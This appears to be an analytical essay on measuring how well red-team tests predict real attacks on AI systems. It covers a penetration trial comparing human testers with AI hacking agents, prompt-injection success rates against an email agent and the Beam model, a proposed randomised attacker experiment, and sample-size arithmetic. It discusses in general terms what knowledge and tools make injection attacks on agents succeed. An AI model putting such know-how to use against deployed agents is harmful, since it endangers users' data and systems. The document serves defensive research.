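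The ten people found 49 different flaws. Eight of them found one flaw and six found another, but most of the rest were found by only one or two people. Even on the same network, with the same instructions, one expert's results poorly predicted what the next would find.

The top-ranked participant had done a lot of reconnaissance from outside before the official start, and Lin and colleagues say this sped up the attack. That may be true, but this person might have come first without it. Only random assignment can separate the effect of preparation from the skill of people who choose to prepare.

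Lin and colleagues also directly varied what the attacker knew. They chose four flaws that people had found but their own AI agent, ARTEMIS, had missed. They then gave ARTEMIS five levels of hints, with up to two hours at each level. With the most detailed hints, it found three or four of the flaws (the paper's table and text disagree about one). When told only which machine to look at, it found at most one. They ran each flaw only once at each level, so the sizes of these differences mean little. But the method is close to what AI security testing needs, which is to keep the target and the attacker the same and change only what the attacker knows.

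The trial is also a small check on whether capture-the-flag exercises predict how well agents perform on a live network. ARTEMIS and another agent, CyAgent, both running on GPT-5, had solved similar shares of a standard set of exercises (48.6% and 45.9%). On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent scored 19.4. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, takes this as proof that such exercises don't necessarily indicate real-world performance.

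That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Each agent had only one run, and the scoring gives more points for difficult and serious flaws. By simple count, ARTEMIS had six valid findings and CyAgent had four. CyAgent also stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten, so the main thing the exercises failed to measure may have been how long an agent keeps working rather than how skilled it is. Jones works for Gray Swan, which sells security testing.

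The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, which made attacks easier. Ten hours is also short, since most professional tests last one to two weeks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their sample was too small for statistical tests.

### An experiment for AI systems

A larger experiment could estimate how much each advantage helps an attacker. The vendor of the email agent could set up copies of it with invented staff and mail. Organisers would recruit several hundred attackers, measure their skill in a qualifying round on a different system and divide them into skill bands. Within each band, they would randomly assign each attacker one condition from every row of this table.

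| What varies | Conditions | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge supplied | Product name only, or a file on the agent's instructions, tools and filters | The value of knowing the target |
| Reconnaissance | None, or 20 hours with a practice copy | What outsiders can learn for themselves, and how much it helps |
| Tools | Attacks written by hand, or any software the attacker likes | The value of automation |
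| Query limit | 20 or 200 attempts | The value of persistence |
| Monitoring | Off, or on with account bans | How far a live service's defences reduce success |

Because the assignments are independent, people with and without the file are equally likely to have automated tools, have a practice copy or face monitoring. Organisers can therefore use every participant in every comparison instead of running five separate experiments.

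Attackers who do reconnaissance should write down what they believe about the agent, and how sure they are, before they attack. Organisers can then check those beliefs against the facts. This would show how much of the file an outsider can reconstruct in 20 hours and how often attackers act on mistakes. Such mistakes matter because a wrong name halved the success of one attack on GPT-4o.

The main result should be the time and money each person spends before a first success. These are closer to what a criminal cares about than a success rate per attempt, and they don't depend on how many rough drafts a person tries. Somebody who gives up after 30 hours should be recorded as needing more than 30 hours, because leaving such people out would make the agent look easier to break than it is.

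So far the experiment only measures success under different conditions. To test whether its results predict later attacks, the vendor would also have to publish a forecast, for example that half of all attackers with a practice copy will succeed within 25 hours. A fresh group would then attack the released product, and the vendor would compare their times with the forecast. Real incidents that investigators can reconstruct would be a harder and better test.

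### How many attackers would it take?

The number depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. Take the success rates that Alizadeh and colleagues reported with neutral wording and with both names correct, rounded to 12.7% and 16.8%. (The match with the 12.7% rate of flaw rediscovery is a coincidence.)

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the measured rate varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two groups of n attempts, the variances add up to

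(0.127 × 0.873 + 0.168 × 0.832) / n ≈ 0.2506 / n

and the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is the square root of that.

Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. To keep to that risk, organisers announce a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For that, the real difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting 4.1 percentage points equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

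n = 2.80² × 0.2506 / 0.041² ≈ 1,170

independent attempts in each group.

Attempts by the same person aren't independent, because a skilled person tends to succeed repeatedly and a beginner tends to fail repeatedly. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the organisers have to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person makes 20 attempts and the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.1, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many attempts as it would if all attempts were independent. Each group then needs about 3,400 attempts, or 170 people, so the two groups need 340 people in total.

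Asking each person for more attempts helps surprisingly little. At a correlation of 0.1, one person's attempts never carry as much information as ten independent ones, so each group needs at least 117 people however long they work. The 50 most active entrants in the Arena made about 240,000 attempts, but for comparing groups of people, those attempts would be worth fewer than 500 independent ones. (Comparisons between models suffer less, because the same people attacked many of them.)

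The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, so a pilot study should estimate it first. The number of people needed depends heavily on it, and at 0.3 each group needs about 390. The formula also assumes that every attempt by one person is equally likely to succeed, which isn't true if people learn from earlier attempts.

Detecting larger effects takes far fewer people. About a dozen independent attempts per group would be enough to detect the rise from 20% to 70% that Xie and colleagues found with a coding assistant's internal prompt. A sensible approach would start with knowledge that seems likely to matter a lot, such as the agent's instructions and filters, and leave the names until later.

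Organisers may also want to know whether one advantage changes the effect of another, for instance whether the file helps beginners more than experts. With groups of equal size, detecting a 4.1-point difference between the beginners' gain and the experts' gain takes about four times as many people, or about 1,360 in all.

Recording only whether each person ever succeeds would waste much of this effort, because the two groups would look almost the same. If each person makes 20 independent attempts, 93% succeed at least once when the success rate per attempt is 12.7%, and 97% do when it is 16.8%. The average number of attempts needed for a first success falls from about eight to six, which is easier to see.

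### What should a test report state?

Readers who want to judge a test's predictive validity need at least the following information.

1. The exact version of the system, and which filters, monitoring and account bans were on.
2. What counted as an attempt and as a success, who judged it, and how often the judge was wrong.
3. How many people or programs attacked, how skilled they were and how the attempts were divided among them.
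4. What the attackers knew at the start, what they learned for themselves and any help they got later.
5. Their tools, time, money and query limits.
6. Success rates per attempt, per target and per attacker, with margins of error, and the time and cost to first success, including attackers who never succeeded.
7. Which kinds of attack the rules excluded, and whether the developer had trained on similar ones.
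8. A dated forecast with a number in it, a description of the attackers it covers, and later the outcome.

TIBER-EU already requires some of this. Testers must report which targets they reached and missed, which attack paths worked and failed, and any help they were given (a "leg-up"). Severity scores such as Anthropic's draft scale could help define what counts as a success.

The Arena study also does well on much of the list, particularly in defining success and describing what entrants could see. But Dziemian and colleagues don't numerically forecast later attacks, and entrants chose their own targets and effort, so nobody can tell from the results what difference more knowledge would have made.

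Gray Swan could now run a better check, because it held the Arena in late 2025 and five more times between the start of 2026 and August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If a model stays unchanged from one round to the next, Gray Swan could publish a forecast after the first round and test it in the second, ideally with new entrants. The forecast would still be about contest entrants rather than criminals. CAISI expects to use contest data to advise on the design of later contests, so this is a good time to add a forecast to them.

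### Automated attackers trained on contest data

Reflection, an American AI developer, also hired Gray Swan to attack its Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on a range of attack strategies, including real ones from the Arena. To test indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents at work, paired each with a hostile goal, and replayed the records on Beam with text written by Shade. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

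Reflection reports both how often single attempts succeeded and how many scenarios Shade broke at least once. Single injection attempts rarely worked, but Shade eventually broke most of the scenarios.

The same document reports an easier test of the same model, which used a fixed hostile message. Without defensive instructions, 3.1% of 949 attacks on simulated office tasks succeeded. Adding a short policy cut this to 0.3%. Reflection warns that these figures don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The Shade results support that warning, though the scenarios were different and Shade had many more tries.

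Shade is a good candidate for the experiment because its makers can give it a precise amount of knowledge, run it hundreds of times and record every query. But 340 runs of Shade show how much one attacker's results vary by chance, not how much people differ, so a narrow margin of error could give false confidence in a forecast.

Gray Swan trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so Reflection advises caution in comparing results across models. An attacker that has practised on one developer's models may make them look weaker than a rival's. If developers train their defences on the same Arena attacks that Shade learns from, Shade's failures may show only that the defences have seen those methods before. A fair test needs some attackers, human or automated, that have learned from other material.

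Reflection gives less information about its other tests. It reports 1,500 hours of testing by two outside firms and more than 2,000 attempts by its own staff, but not how many of those attacks worked. Without those results, readers can learn almost nothing about risk from the hours of testing. Reflection also doesn't say what Shade knew about Beam's safeguards in the Shade test, or how much each success cost.

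### Safety, secrecy, money and law

A company's real inbox is both the most realistic and the most dangerous place to test an email agent. The ECB lists crashes, interrupted services and lost or disclosed data among the risks of live testing. In the university trial, a researcher watched the AI agents at all times and could stop them, while IT staff monitored the network. Gray Swan uses simulated environments instead, and Fredrikson told Kahn that the company checks whether agents can escape from them.

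Material that prepares testers well, such as a file explaining an agent's filters, would be just as useful to a criminal. Organisers can limit this risk by using invented data, changing passwords and labels after the test, and testing under confidentiality agreements. A developer can still publish how long testers with each level of knowledge took to succeed for the first time, without publishing the attacks.

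Human attackers cost more than automated ones. Hiring 340 people at the university trial's fee of $2,000 each would cost $680,000, more than twice the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $291 for a 16-hour run, so 340 runs would cost about $99,000. Either sum is probably too much for a single company, but looks reasonable for a developer whose agent reads mail for thousands of companies, or for several developers sharing the cost.

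The law may rule out parts of a realistic attack. The ECB tells banks to get legal advice before testers collect employees' passwords or try to trick staff in person. AI testers also often lack protection under leading developers' terms of use, even when they test in good faith, as Sinha and colleagues note. A tester who sends hostile mail to a commercial agent could lose the account or face legal action. The company can consent to a test of its own mailbox, but not on behalf of its vendor or the suppliers whose letters are in the inbox. The university trial avoided much of this risk because a written policy protected participants who followed its rules.

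Combining two tests would be cheaper and safer. The large randomised experiment would run on copies of the agent with invented mail, and a small threat-led test on the live product would check whether the copies were realistic. Suppose the experiment predicts that 40% of prepared attackers will succeed within ten hours. If ten comparable testers then attack the live agent separately and at most one succeeds, the prediction is probably too high, because a result that low would occur only about 5% of the time if 40% were right. Ten testers would be too few to distinguish 40% from 50%, but they could reveal a badly unrealistic copy.
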